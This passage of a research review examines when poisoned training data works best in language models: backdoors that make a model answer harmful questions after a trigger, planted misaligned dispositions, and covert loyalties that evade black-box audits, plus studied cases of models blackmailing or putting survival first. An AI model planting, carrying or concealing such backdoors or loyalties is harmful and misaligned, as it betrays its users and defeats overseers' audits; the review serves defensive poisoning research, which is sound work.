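The GPT-3.5 result gives a rough idea of how precise the test must be. The learning rate averages half its peak during a linear decay to zero. If the number of documents needed rises with a falling rate as it did for GPT-3.5, halving the rate would require about 1.5 times as many. An attack that takes 250 documents at the peak rate, measured straight away, would take about 365 during the decay. Late placement would then need fewer documents only if forgetting raised the number needed for early placement above 365. To detect this difference, the researchers would have to test counts between 250 and 500, with several repeats of each.

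Two additions would help explain the result. Testing each model right after its last poisoned document, as well as at the end, would separate learning from forgetting. Another group of models could receive late poison with the learning rate held at its peak until the end. If late poison worked well in that group but poorly during the decay, the low learning rate would be the cause. The clean data should stay the same at first, because switching to a curated mix could change how quickly the model forgets. Once the effect of the schedule is known, the researchers could repeat the test with a realistic mid-training mix and with post-training, which can raise or lower the measured success rate.

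This experiment would take little compute at a small scale. Training a 600-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which is roughly 30 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at 40% of its maximum speed. Testing five document counts and two placements, with three repeats each, would take 30 runs and about 900 chip-hours. The actual total would be lower, since all the late-poison models with the same random seed can share one run up to the start of the decay. A single 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens would take about 14,000 chip-hours. A practical experiment would therefore measure the full curve in small models and then check one or two counts in a large one.

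## Poisoned examples at the start, throughout or at the end of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs are short enough for researchers to vary the order of the examples and the learning rate separately, and to repeat each run several times. Souly and colleagues did this with Meta's assistant model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread throughout the run. About 100 poisoned examples at the end worked nearly as well when the learning rate was constant, but failed when it fell linearly. Further tests suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed rises more slowly than the learning rate falls, so late examples could still work better than early ones if the model forgets enough of the early ones.

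### One backdoor in three positions

The backdoor was meant to make the model answer harmful questions, which it would normally refuse, whenever the trigger followed the question. Each training set contained harmless instructions with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which the question ended with the trigger and the answer complied. There was one refusal for every poisoned example. The model trained once on 1,000 or 10,000 examples, in batches of 32 at a learning rate of 0.00005. The researchers ran each setting five times and highlighted the median.

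The fine-tuning examples were either all shuffled, or the poisoned examples and matching refusals were placed together in one mixed block at the beginning or end. Shuffling worked best with both dataset sizes. Placing 100 or more poisoned examples at the end had a similar effect, but 20 were not enough.

Shuffling also spreads the poison over more gradient steps. A block with 20 poisoned examples and 20 refusals fills little more than one batch, so all the poison falls within two steps. Shuffled among 10,000 examples, the same 20 would appear in about 19 of the run's 313 steps. With 100 poisoned examples, the poison would appear in about seven steps as a block and 86 when shuffled. The advantage of shuffling may therefore come from the number of steps that include poison, as the density experiments on Pythia suggested. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely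 Breaks Safety* (2025) supports this explanation by reporting that fine-tuning on certain harmless-looking examples damaged a model's safety training much more when the batches were smaller, which also means more steps for the same data.

Another possible reason is that clean examples help the model link the poisoned behaviour to the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every request for these lists contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests contained other names or no name, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that poisoned examples alone are consistent with the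 behaviour belonging to either the task or the trigger, and that clean examples of the same task rule out the task.

This probably explains little of the Llama result. The blocks already provided that contrast because they contained harmful questions without the trigger. Shuffling mixes in harmless instructions, which are a different kind of data, and Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated instruction data weakened the effect.

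### Conflicting descriptions of early poison

Comparing the first block with the last is a cleaner test of timing, because the poisoned examples are equally concentrated in both. However, Souly and colleagues describe the early results inconsistently. They write in the text that 20 poisoned examples were sufficient at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end, yet they call early poison "mostly ineffective" for both dataset sizes in the captions of the relevant graphs.

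The two descriptions may be compatible. The researchers argue that when 20 poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed did not completely remove the backdoor. If it still worked on a minority of prompts, it would seem successful compared with poisoned examples at the end, which had no effect, but unsuccessful compared with poisoned examples shuffled throughout. It is unclear how well the 20 early examples worked, because the text does not give their success rate.

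A comparison at 20 examples is also unreliable, because the success rate rises steeply around that number. For shuffled poison in a set of 10,000 examples, a formula fitted to the Llama results gives a success rate of 11% with 10 poisoned examples, 55% with 20 and 86% with 100. These figures are rough, since the corresponding formula for GPT-3.5-turbo reaches 80% at 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, while the paper's text reports that 50 to 90 were needed.

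*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows how much individual runs can differ in this range. Its experiments used 15 to 24 poisoned examples, with three runs for each number. Average success rose from 31% at 15 to 94% at 24, but was 73% at 20, 79% at 21 and 69% at 22. The standard deviation at 20 was 17 percentage points, partly because some random selections of poisoned examples worked much better than others. If the Llama runs varied as much, the difference between two medians of five runs would have a standard error of about 13 points. A large gap between early and late blocks would still be convincing, but a small one could be due to chance.

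### Why 20 late examples might fail

The difference, if real, is odd. At a constant learning rate, one would expect poison at the very end to work at least as well, since the model has no time to forget it. Souly and colleagues suggest that the harmless fine-tuning beforehand changed the weights so that the backdoor was harder to learn. As support, they note that a late attack needed fewer poisoned examples after about 1,000 clean examples than after about 10,000. They say they have no good explanation for how this would happen.

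Adam's averaging of gradients may also contribute, because it delays the effect of each batch. If training ends right after a two-step block, the model has received only about 15% of the block's total update. If the block lasts seven steps, as it does with 100 poisoned examples, the model has received about a third.

A block at the start doesn't have this problem. The running averages are still empty, and Adam corrects for that, so the first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate in the direction that lowers the loss on the poisoned batch. This would explain why a very small block works better at the start than at the end, but not why a late attack should be harder with 10,000 clean examples than with 1,000. Nobody has tested this explanation. A test could reset the optimizer before the late block, or add a few clean batches after it so that the remaining momentum takes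 effect.

### A late block under linear decay

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment with a learning rate that started at 0.00005 and fell linearly. Shuffled poison worked about as well as before, but late poison became ineffective, which they attribute to the low learning rate at the end of training.

The calculation below shows how low the rate was, assuming it fell to zero. The last column converts each block into the equivalent number of steps at the starting rate.

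| Poisoned examples at the end | All examples | Steps in the block | Average rate, as a share of the starting rate | Equivalent full-rate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 2% | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 10% | 0.6 |
| 250 | 1,000 | 15.6 | 25% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6.3 | 1% | 0.06 |
| 250 | 10,000 | 15.6 | 2.5% | 0.4 |

At a constant learning rate, 100 poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning succeeded with about six full-rate steps. Under linear decay, every block of poisoned examples amounted to less than that, so their failure is unsurprising.

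The failure is also weak evidence about poison that is spread through a whole learning rate decay. In Olmo 3's mid-training, the learning rate starts high and falls linearly to zero over the stage, so the model would train on scattered poisoned documents at every rate in between. The closest fine-tuning equivalent is shuffled poison under linear decay, which worked well. A late block corresponds to poisoned documents that all happen to fall in the last few percent of the stage.

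### How many more examples a lower rate requires

To isolate the effect of the learning rate, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 10,000 examples, with poisoned examples shuffled throughout, at seven constant rates from 0.000005 to 0.00005. Lower rates required more poisoned examples, but the attack could reach a high success rate over a range of learning rates.

The GPT-3.5-turbo experiment gives clearer numbers. The backdoor made the model answer in German, and the poison was scattered among 1,000 examples. Lowering the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, or by a factor of 4.5. If the relationship is a power law, the number needed is proportional to

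(learning rate)^(−0.54)

The exponent is uncertain because the researchers tested only multiples of ten. One true threshold could be anywhere from just above 10 to 20, and the other from just above 80 to 90, so the ratio could be between 4 and 9 and the exponent between 0.5 and 0.8. Random variation between runs adds further uncertainty. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, a rate about ten times lower reduced a document's initial effect to about a quarter, which suggests a similar exponent of 0.6.

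The power law must fail at some point, because a model learns almost nothing at a sufficiently low learning rate. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted seven backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. With all the weights trainable, most of the backdoors worked reliably at a peak learning rate of 0.00001. None worked at 0.000001, even though the model had trained on poisoned examples nearly 4,000 times in such a run, judging by the number of steps.

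Rounding may have made that limit sharper. Huang and colleagues trained entirely in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Adding 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02 in that format leaves the weight unchanged, so many updates may have had no effect. Large pretraining runs usually avoid this problem by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, so the cut-off at 0.000001 may not apply to late poison in general.

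### The break-even point

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much forgetting would offset the low learning rate. Suppose that late examples train at a share r of the early rate, and that the end of training leaves a share S of the early examples' effect but all of the late examples' effect. Reaching a given success rate then takes fewer late examples than early ones if

S < r^0.54

S measures effect in numbers of examples, not in attack success. If 100 early examples have the same effect as 50 fresh ones, S is 50%. The table gives ranges because the exponent is uncertain, and its last row goes beyond the rates covered by the GPT-3.5 experiment.

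| Late rate, as a share of the early rate | Late examples needed, relative to the early rate with no forgetting | Loss of early effect at which both positions are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.5 times (1.4–1.7) | 31% (29–42%) |
| 1/4 | 2.1 times (2.0–3.0) | 53% (50–67%) |
| 1/10 | 3.5 times (3.2–6.2) | 71% (68–84%) |
| 1/16 | 4.5 times (4–9) | 78% (75–89%) |
| 1/50 | 8.4 times (7–22) | 88% (86–95%) |

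So when the learning rate is a sixteenth of its early value, late poison has more effect than early poison only if the model loses more than about 78% of what it learned from the early poison. These thresholds would be higher if the amount learned were proportional to the learning rate.

Poison scattered evenly over a linear decay to zero is trained on at all these learning rates. By the same power law, its examples would have about 65% of their full-rate effect on average, so an attacker would need about 1.5 times as many. Late placement would then work better than early placement if early poison lost more than about 35% of its effect. A difference of this size would be hard to see in the Llama graphs, which may be why shuffled poison seemed to work equally well with and without decay.

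The Llama blocks allow a crude estimate of how much the model forgot. At a constant learning rate, 100 late examples worked. If the captions are right and even 250 early ones mostly failed, the clean training afterwards removed more than 60% of the early examples' effect. Late poison could then be as effective as early poison at roughly a fifth of the early learning rate, or between a sixth and a third given the range of exponents. Xu and colleagues reached a similar rule from their experiments with web searches, advising developers to save the most important pairs for near the end but use them before the learning rate drops below roughly 25% of its maximum.

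This estimate probably favours late poison, because it uses forgetting measured at a constant learning rate. When the rate falls, later clean steps are smaller and should erase less of the early poison. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), two kinds of backdoor in the language model BERT survived clean fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00002, but their success fell below 50% at 0.00007. Lowering the learning rate during training can thus weaken late poison while protecting early poison. Researchers would have to measure forgetting under the schedule that sets the late rate to find the real break-even point.

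### Why the rate mattered less for Pythia

The GPT-3.5 power law does not fit the Pythia checkpoints, where a learning rate nine times higher left the number of poisoned batches almost unchanged. The experiments differ in several ways, and no one has tested which difference matters.

The most plausible explanation is that the Pythia runs used batches made entirely of poisoned sequences. Each gradient was averaged over 1,024 of these sequences, so it contained little noise, and the next poisoned batch followed immediately. The GPT-3.5 runs used a batch size of one, so their poisoned steps were also fully poisoned, but each gradient came from a single example, and the next poisoned example came an average of 10 to 50 steps later. The effect of one small, noisy update might be too weak to last that long.

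The optimizer could explain part of the difference, but only through its delay, which affects four consecutive batches more than scattered examples. Its rescaling of gradients would make the learning rate matter in both experiments. As Xu and colleagues point out, rescaling keeps the size of each step roughly proportional to the learning rate, whatever the batch size.

The number of trainable weights may matter as well. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably uses a method such as LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to them. One of these matrices normally starts at zero, so the model may respond to a low learning rate differently than it would if all its weights were trained, as Pythia's were. In Huang and colleagues' tests, one backdoor reached only 35% success with LoRA at a rate of 0.00003 and needed 0.0001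 to reach 100%, whereas backdoors trained with all the weights generally worked by 0.00001. But the rate mattered with both methods, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

Poison in a real corpus would be scattered among clean documents, as in the GPT-3.5 runs, and would rarely fill a batch. The fine-tuning results are therefore probably a better guide than the Pythia results to how much a low rate would weaken poison in mid-training. But the fine-tuning runs lasted at most 1,000 steps and used models that had already finished training. A mid-training stage can last tens of thousands of steps, which gives the model far more time to forget the poison.

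## Documents about AI behaviour added early or late in training

Besides the triggered backdoors described so far, poisoned documents could give a model a general disposition that needs no trigger, such as putting its own survival ahead of its instructions. The best evidence on timing comes from models trained on invented accounts of AI systems behaving well or badly. Before post-training, the models changed most when researchers added these documents late, even though models that received them throughout training saw about ten times as many. After post-training, adding the documents late no longer had an advantage for good behaviour, but only late placement left a model worse than one trained without them.

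### How a disposition differs from a backdoor

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say an attacker can subvert a model in three ways, by giving it a political bias, planting a backdoor, or instilling a secret loyalty, which makes the model work for the attacker in many situations without a trigger. They worry least about bias, because testers can find it by asking the model about politics, and most about secret loyalties, because a scheming model would hide them.

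The rest of the training data also affects a disposition differently from a triggered backdoor. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, but it often discusses AI, and this discussion can strengthen or weaken a disposition throughout training. In the experiments described below, a filter for text about AI and hostile non-human minds flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents. Post-training also affects a disposition directly by teaching the model how an assistant should behave, whereas a backdoor can survive post-training data that never contains its trigger.

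### The same kind of document at three times

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. They tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, an aligned one that respects what the developers intend and a misaligned one. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

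For 2,671 of these questions, language models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, in the form of research papers, news articles, lectures and film plots. The AI acts well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The researchers generated no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, so results on those questions show whether an effect carries over to new situations.

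The researchers added the documents on three schedules. Some models received them throughout pretraining and mid-training, and others only in mid-training, at about 1% of the tokens in both cases. A third group went through ordinary mid-training and then a final continuation of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from mid-training. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the questions that had matching documents.

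| AI behaviour in the documents | When added | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added documents | – | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good | Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good | Final continuation | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad | Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
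| Bad | Final continuation | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, documents added later had a larger effect, whether they raised or lowered misalignment. This also held on questions without matching documents, where the baseline model chose the misaligned action 39.6% of the time. Bad documents raised this to 59.8% when added in mid-training and 67.9% in the final continuation, but only to 40.1% when added throughout.

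Guessing would score 50%, so the untouched model was not far from guessing. The 50.8% for bad documents added throughout training could mean that the model had learned bad behaviour or had just become less sure of the answer. The two late results are well above 50%, so they are much better evidence of a planted disposition.

The models that received documents throughout training got the full mid-training dose on top of 5 billion earlier tokens. Yet they changed less than the models that received documents only in mid-training, so unless the difference is chance, the earlier documents must have weakened the effect of the later ones. In the model with bad documents throughout, misaligned answers fell sharply over the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, although the share of bad documents stayed the same. Mid-training also introduced practice with multiple-choice questions, which could change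 the scores, but the model that received bad documents only in mid-training had the same practice and became worse. Tice and colleagues have no good explanation.

The two late placements are easier to compare because both used the same number of synthetic tokens, and in both the learning rate followed a cosine from 0.000225 to zero. The larger effect of the final continuation therefore cannot come from a higher average learning rate. It is probably due to less forgetting, because the continuation lasted only about 240 steps, compared with about 12,000 for mid-training, and contained much less other text. However, Tice and colleagues did not run a continuation without synthetic documents, so the extra training itself may have contributed.

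### What post-training changed

All the models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as dangerous or toxic requests, rather than the deception and power-seeking that the test questions cover.

Adding documents about good AI behaviour throughout training gave the best result in the table, with 13.2% misaligned answers, followed by 15.2% when they were added in the final continuation. The gap is too small to show which timing is better, because the standard errors are 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points and reflect only differences between prompt formats. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the scores were 9.3% and 9.4%. In models whose other training data had been filtered to remove text about AI, adding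 the documents in the final continuation gave better results than adding them throughout when there was no system prompt (11.9% against 15.6%), but worse results with each of the three system prompts.

Adding good documents only in mid-training was the least effective of the three timings under every system prompt, with or without filtering. Lateness alone doesn't easily explain this, since mid-training comes later than most of pretraining. Perhaps the disposition survives post-training only if the documents are very numerous or very recent, but three timings with one run each can't establish that.

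*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents, cites Tice and colleagues as finding that adding documents late in training was somewhat less effective. This is accurate for the post-trained models that were given good documents, but not for the models before post-training or those given bad documents.

The results for bad documents are closer to what an attacker would want. Post-training reduced misaligned answers from 67.2% to 44.6% when the documents were added in mid-training, and from 73.5% to 45.7% when they were added in the final continuation. After the same post-training, both models were still about 10 percentage points worse than the untouched model. By this comparison, roughly two fifths of the planted effect survived. The gap was also 9 to 10 points on questions without matching documents.

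Adding documents about AI behaving badly throughout training had the opposite result. After post-training, that model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, 8 percentage points less often than the untouched model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour helps a model represent it clearly, so post-training can suppress it more easily. This evidence suggests that an attacker who spread 5.5 billion tokens of such documents over the whole run would have made the finished model slightly safer.

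For this disposition, adding the documents late in training took less text and also changed the direction of the final effect. But even the models that received bad documents late chose the aligned action more than half the time after post-training.

### Limits of the comparison with poisoning

In these experiments, the models trained on the late documents at a fairly high average learning rate, as in Olmo 3's mid-training. Pretraining ended at a rate of 0.000012, but both late stages restarted at 0.000225, which is three quarters of the original peak and 19 times the final pretraining rate. The experiments therefore do not test very low learning rates, and the results provide little evidence about documents that all fall in the last few steps of a decay.

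The researchers also tested the models every 2,000 steps during mid-training. The rate of misaligned answers usually came close to its final value early in the stage, while the learning rate was still high. This suggests that far fewer documents might have been enough. The tests do not show whether the later documents would have worked as well on their own, because the model had already changed by the time it was trained on them.

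The number of documents was still very large by the standards of poisoning. Documents average about 740 tokens in the full synthetic collection and about 1,500 in the part that OpenAI later reused, so 500 million tokens is between 340,000 and 680,000 documents. That is about 1,200 times as much text as in the 250-document attack of Souly and colleagues. If the documents were spread evenly over the 2,671 questions, each situation would have had roughly 130 to 250. The similarity to the attack's 250 documents is probably a coincidence, because documents about different situations teach related behaviour and so reinforce one another.

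The content of the documents mattered as well as the amount. Tice and colleagues also mid-trained a model on 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This had much less effect than the documents about specific high-stakes choices. They think this may be partly because most of the text in novels is about plot and scenery. The fiction was also less like the test questions, so the documents about high-stakes choices may have worked partly because they resembled those questions.

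A multiple-choice answer is a weak test of how a model would act. It shows which action the model rates as likely for an AI, but carrying out a deception over many steps requires abilities that these small models lack. The researchers also trained only one model for each condition, so the error bars do not include variation between training runs.

No model was given the documents in pretraining alone. The published comparison is between models given the documents late in training and models given them both early and late. Comparing early with late poison also requires a model given the documents only early, to show how much of an early disposition survives mid-training.

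### Safety data from the start or from partway through

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing of safety data in models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data was harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In some runs, the researchers also marked harmful text with a special tag. The models received the safety data from the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until they received it, they trained only on safe text.

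The best point to start adding safety data depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, models that received the data from the 20% or 60% mark onwards were the least likely to comply with harmful requests, both before and after instruction tuning. Starting at the beginning worked best when the researchers generated several candidate continuations and discarded those for which the model predicted that the harmful-content tag would come next. They show the success rates only in graphs, without exact figures.

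An early start seemed to help most after further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken a model's safety training. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% produced the most robust models, and the graph's caption describes both 0% and 20% as beneficial. With the tag-based method, starting at 0% was best. Against prompts optimised to break the model's defences, however, starting at 20% or 60% was much better than 0% with the tag-based method, and timing made no clear difference with ordinary sampling.

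These results do not support a simple rule that the effects of early data last longer. Every run that used safety data kept it in the training mix until the end of pretraining, for 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens, so an earlier start also meant more safety data. Safety did not rise steadily with the number of tokens, which suggests that timing mattered too. But even the latest start left 40% of pretraining, far more than an anneal, and no run introduced safety data early and then removed it.

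Both studies found that removing bad material was less effective than adding material that explains it. The models that Sam and colleagues trained only on safe text were the least safe before post-training. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned answers from 44.7% to 30.9% by filtering out text about AI, but adding good documents reduced them much more. A developer worried about a planted disposition could therefore add documents that argue against it, without having to find every poisoned document.

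### Larger models and stronger post-training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether the effect would survive in a more realistic training pipeline. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's 2025 reasoning models, and 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, about 340 million tokens. They trained one version on documents showing good AI behaviour, another on documents showing bad behaviour, and a third on none. All three versions then learned to reason through mathematics, coding and question-answering tasks by supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

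On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions still differed in the expected order, but by less than in the smaller models. On most tests of realistic conversations, the versions with good and bad documents scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than the version without documents. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three versions did not differ significantly on average.

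Anthropic had more success with documents about good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base versions of Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude and on stories about AIs that act well. Together, these reduced the model's rate of blackmail in tests from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and even 14 million tokens of them made a clear difference on similar tests. The improvement persisted through reinforcement learning.

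Anthropic's result may differ from OpenAI's because Anthropic's documents explained the principles behind good behaviour and often described Claude itself, but the model, the post-training and the tests also differed. A developer's post-training usually reinforces the good behaviour these documents describe, so the persistence of their effects doesn't show that a harmful disposition from poisoned data would last as long.

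*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how planted motives interact with later training, using models that chose crews for fictional trading voyages. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a fairness charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. They then trained every model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In tests where the motives conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the version trained on the other documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

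The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it had trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents. The profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In ordinary conversation, though, the charter model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

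Here the later data had much more influence than the documents, but timing was not the only difference between them. The later data consisted of direct demonstrations of the tested task, which probably teach a choice far more efficiently than descriptions do. The documents also had less influence when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of supervised examples. In a 26-billion-parameter model, charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points with supervised examples, but by only 8 points when the team used reinforcement learning without reasoning. This may partly explain why the effects faded in OpenAI's model.

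Other work with documents that describe a developer's rules has had similarly mixed results. Baines and colleagues cite *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) as showing that such documents can shape what a model learns from later fine-tuning. According to their summary, *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026) found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist pressure or when later fine-tuning conflicted with the documents. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, used a similar approach with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that chat fine-tuning after training on the documents made the traits robust.

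None of these experiments compared early placement with late placement. They show that whether a disposition survives depends heavily on later training, so a test that stops before post-training can greatly overstate how well late poisoning works.

### Covert loyalties

A covert loyalty combines features of a disposition and a backdoor. The model has to recognise many situations in which it could help a particular person or organisation, give that help, and otherwise behave normally. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited version in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on those views when this would benefit one politician, and to refuse in similar conversations about anyone else.

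After fine-tuning on about 60,000 conversations, the models showed the planted loyalty in about 70% of the intended situations. With the same training method, a simple backdoor that produced a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase reached 100% after 896 examples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the complexity of the loyal behaviour.

Many of the conversations were examples of when not to act on the loyalty. When the researchers left those out, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in 19% of conversations about other politicians and in 22% of conversations where the user did not hold the relevant views. An attacker who wants to hide a loyalty therefore has to plant examples of restraint as well as examples of the loyalty.

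As with simpler backdoors, the poisoned share of the data seemed to matter little. Lamerton and Roger kept the number of exposures at about 48,000 and diluted the poison to 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the training data. The models showed the behaviour in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the intended situations, with no clear trend. Auditors who questioned the models without knowing which politician was involved never detected the loyalty. Inspecting the data was more promising. In a sample of 100 conversations from the 3.125% dataset, a language model gave three its highest concern rating, and one of those was poisoned.

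The researchers planted the loyalty in models that had already completed post-training, so the experiment does not show whether a loyalty planted in mid-training would survive post-training. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Banerjee and Aarne consider it unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could instil a sophisticated loyalty, because the attacker has little control over what the model learns from it. In the closest pretraining experiment, the poison that favoured one company lost most of its effect during clean post-training.

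In the trading experiment, planted motives continued to guide the models when later examples were consistent with either motive, but lost much of their influence when a few examples contradicted them. A developer's post-training data would rarely contradict a loyalty the developer never thought to test for. I therefore expect a narrow loyalty to survive post-training better than the general bad behaviour that Tice and colleagues planted, provided the model learned it. The number of examples needed in fine-tuning suggests that learning the loyalty would be harder than keeping it, whenever the documents appeared in training.

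## Test questions and private facts inserted at different times

Researchers who study memorisation insert known texts into training at known times, then measure what the model still remembers. Their results give rough estimates of how many early exposures have the same effect as one late exposure, which poisoning experiments have not measured. The estimates range from about 1 to about 25, depending on how low the learning rate was for the late exposures and how much training came in between. However, a model can remember a text without having learned a behaviour that would work on new prompts.

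### The same texts in each quarter of training

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of insertion times. The researchers trained six models with about 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and inserted the same collection of texts into a different part of each run: the first half, the second half, or one of the four quarters. They also trained one model with the texts inserted throughout training and one without them.

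The collection included passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies with email addresses and ID codes, chat logs, and questions from standard benchmarks. The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the training text.

The model that received the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training. The model that received them only in the last quarter memorised more than the one that received them throughout. Copies of the models saved during training show that memorisation of Wikipedia passages inserted 256 times rose during the insertions, peaked after the last one and then declined. The researchers show these results only in graphs, which don't give an exact ratio of early to late exposures.

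The late texts had the advantage even though the model trained on them at a much lower learning rate. The rate rose to 0.0004 and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of that. It averaged about 87% of its peak in the first quarter and 15% in the last, a ratio of roughly six to one. At that ratio, the power law from the GPT-3.5 fine-tuning experiment implies that late text would have the larger effect if the model lost more than about 60% of what it learned from the early text, and here it lost nearly all of it.

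Weight decay explains only part of this loss. On its own, it would have left between 35% and 53% of the updates from the first quarter. Interference from later updates must have caused most of the rest. The learning rates after the first quarter sum to about 6.3, which is 15 times the sum that made Xu and colleagues' search model half forget an isolated pair. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but at that rate of forgetting almost nothing would remain.

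### Whether sensitive text belongs early

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training, and suggest that ways of reducing memorisation might also reduce the risk from poisoning. Their results support early placement well as a way to reduce memorisation in a small model over a long run, although they trained only one model for each placement. Their 8-billion-parameter models memorised texts after fewer repetitions than the smaller ones, but Wei and colleagues did not vary the timing in those larger models.

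Moving a suspicious source from the end of a short final stage to its beginning would help a developer little. In the OLMo 2 mid-training experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents inserted early and late had almost the same effect by the end.

The learning rate in the Hubble schedule never went below 10% of its peak, so the results don't cover the last steps of a decay to zero. They also don't show that text in the middle of training is safe.

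When all the copies fall in one quarter, they are also four times closer together than when they are spread over the whole run. The closer spacing probably matters little for the log-probability of a text. Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers four times within 1% of the mid-training stage and others four times spread over the whole stage. The average effect was 0.076 for the first group and 0.080 for the second.

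### How models forget leaked test questions

Benchmark questions often leak into training data, which can make a model look better than it is. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied how long the effect of such a leak lasts in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They trained a model with 124 million parameters and measured training in units of 2.5 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Between the first and second unit, they inserted benchmark questions up to 144 times each.

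After one more unit of clean text, the model still did better on the leaked questions than on similar ones it had never seen. After five more units, it had no advantage left, even on questions it had seen 144 times. In another run, the later training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, and the model kept some of its advantage. A developer who repeats a small mix many times may therefore erase less of what the model learned earlier than the amount of training suggests.

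The researchers also looked at questions whose copies were inserted at random positions over a whole run. Those that appeared early on average had the smallest effect, as expected, but those spread most evenly through training had a larger effect than those that appeared late. Hubble's results seem to conflict with this, but Hubble made a different comparison. It found the largest effect when every copy fell in the last quarter of training, while the "late" questions here were ones whose random positions happened to be later than average.

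Bordt and colleagues then showed an existing 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B, each question from four benchmarks four times. Its accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 more training steps on clean text, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The 1-billion-parameter version gained 15 points and lost 96% of that gain in about 3,500 steps.

The two forgetting curves nearly matched when the researchers allowed the larger model 5.9 times as much text, which is the ratio of the models' sizes. If this pattern held for much larger models, a mid-training stage of a hundred billion tokens would erase much less of what the model had learned before than it does in a small model, but two models are too few to establish that.

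### An estimate from weight decay

Bordt and colleagues calculated how much of each update survives later weight decay, so that they could estimate forgetting in training runs they could not afford to repeat. They first checked this calculation by continuing to train their small model with four different weight-decay settings. Stronger weight decay made the model forget faster, and in every case it forgot faster than it would have from weight decay alone. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on how much of an early exposure remains.

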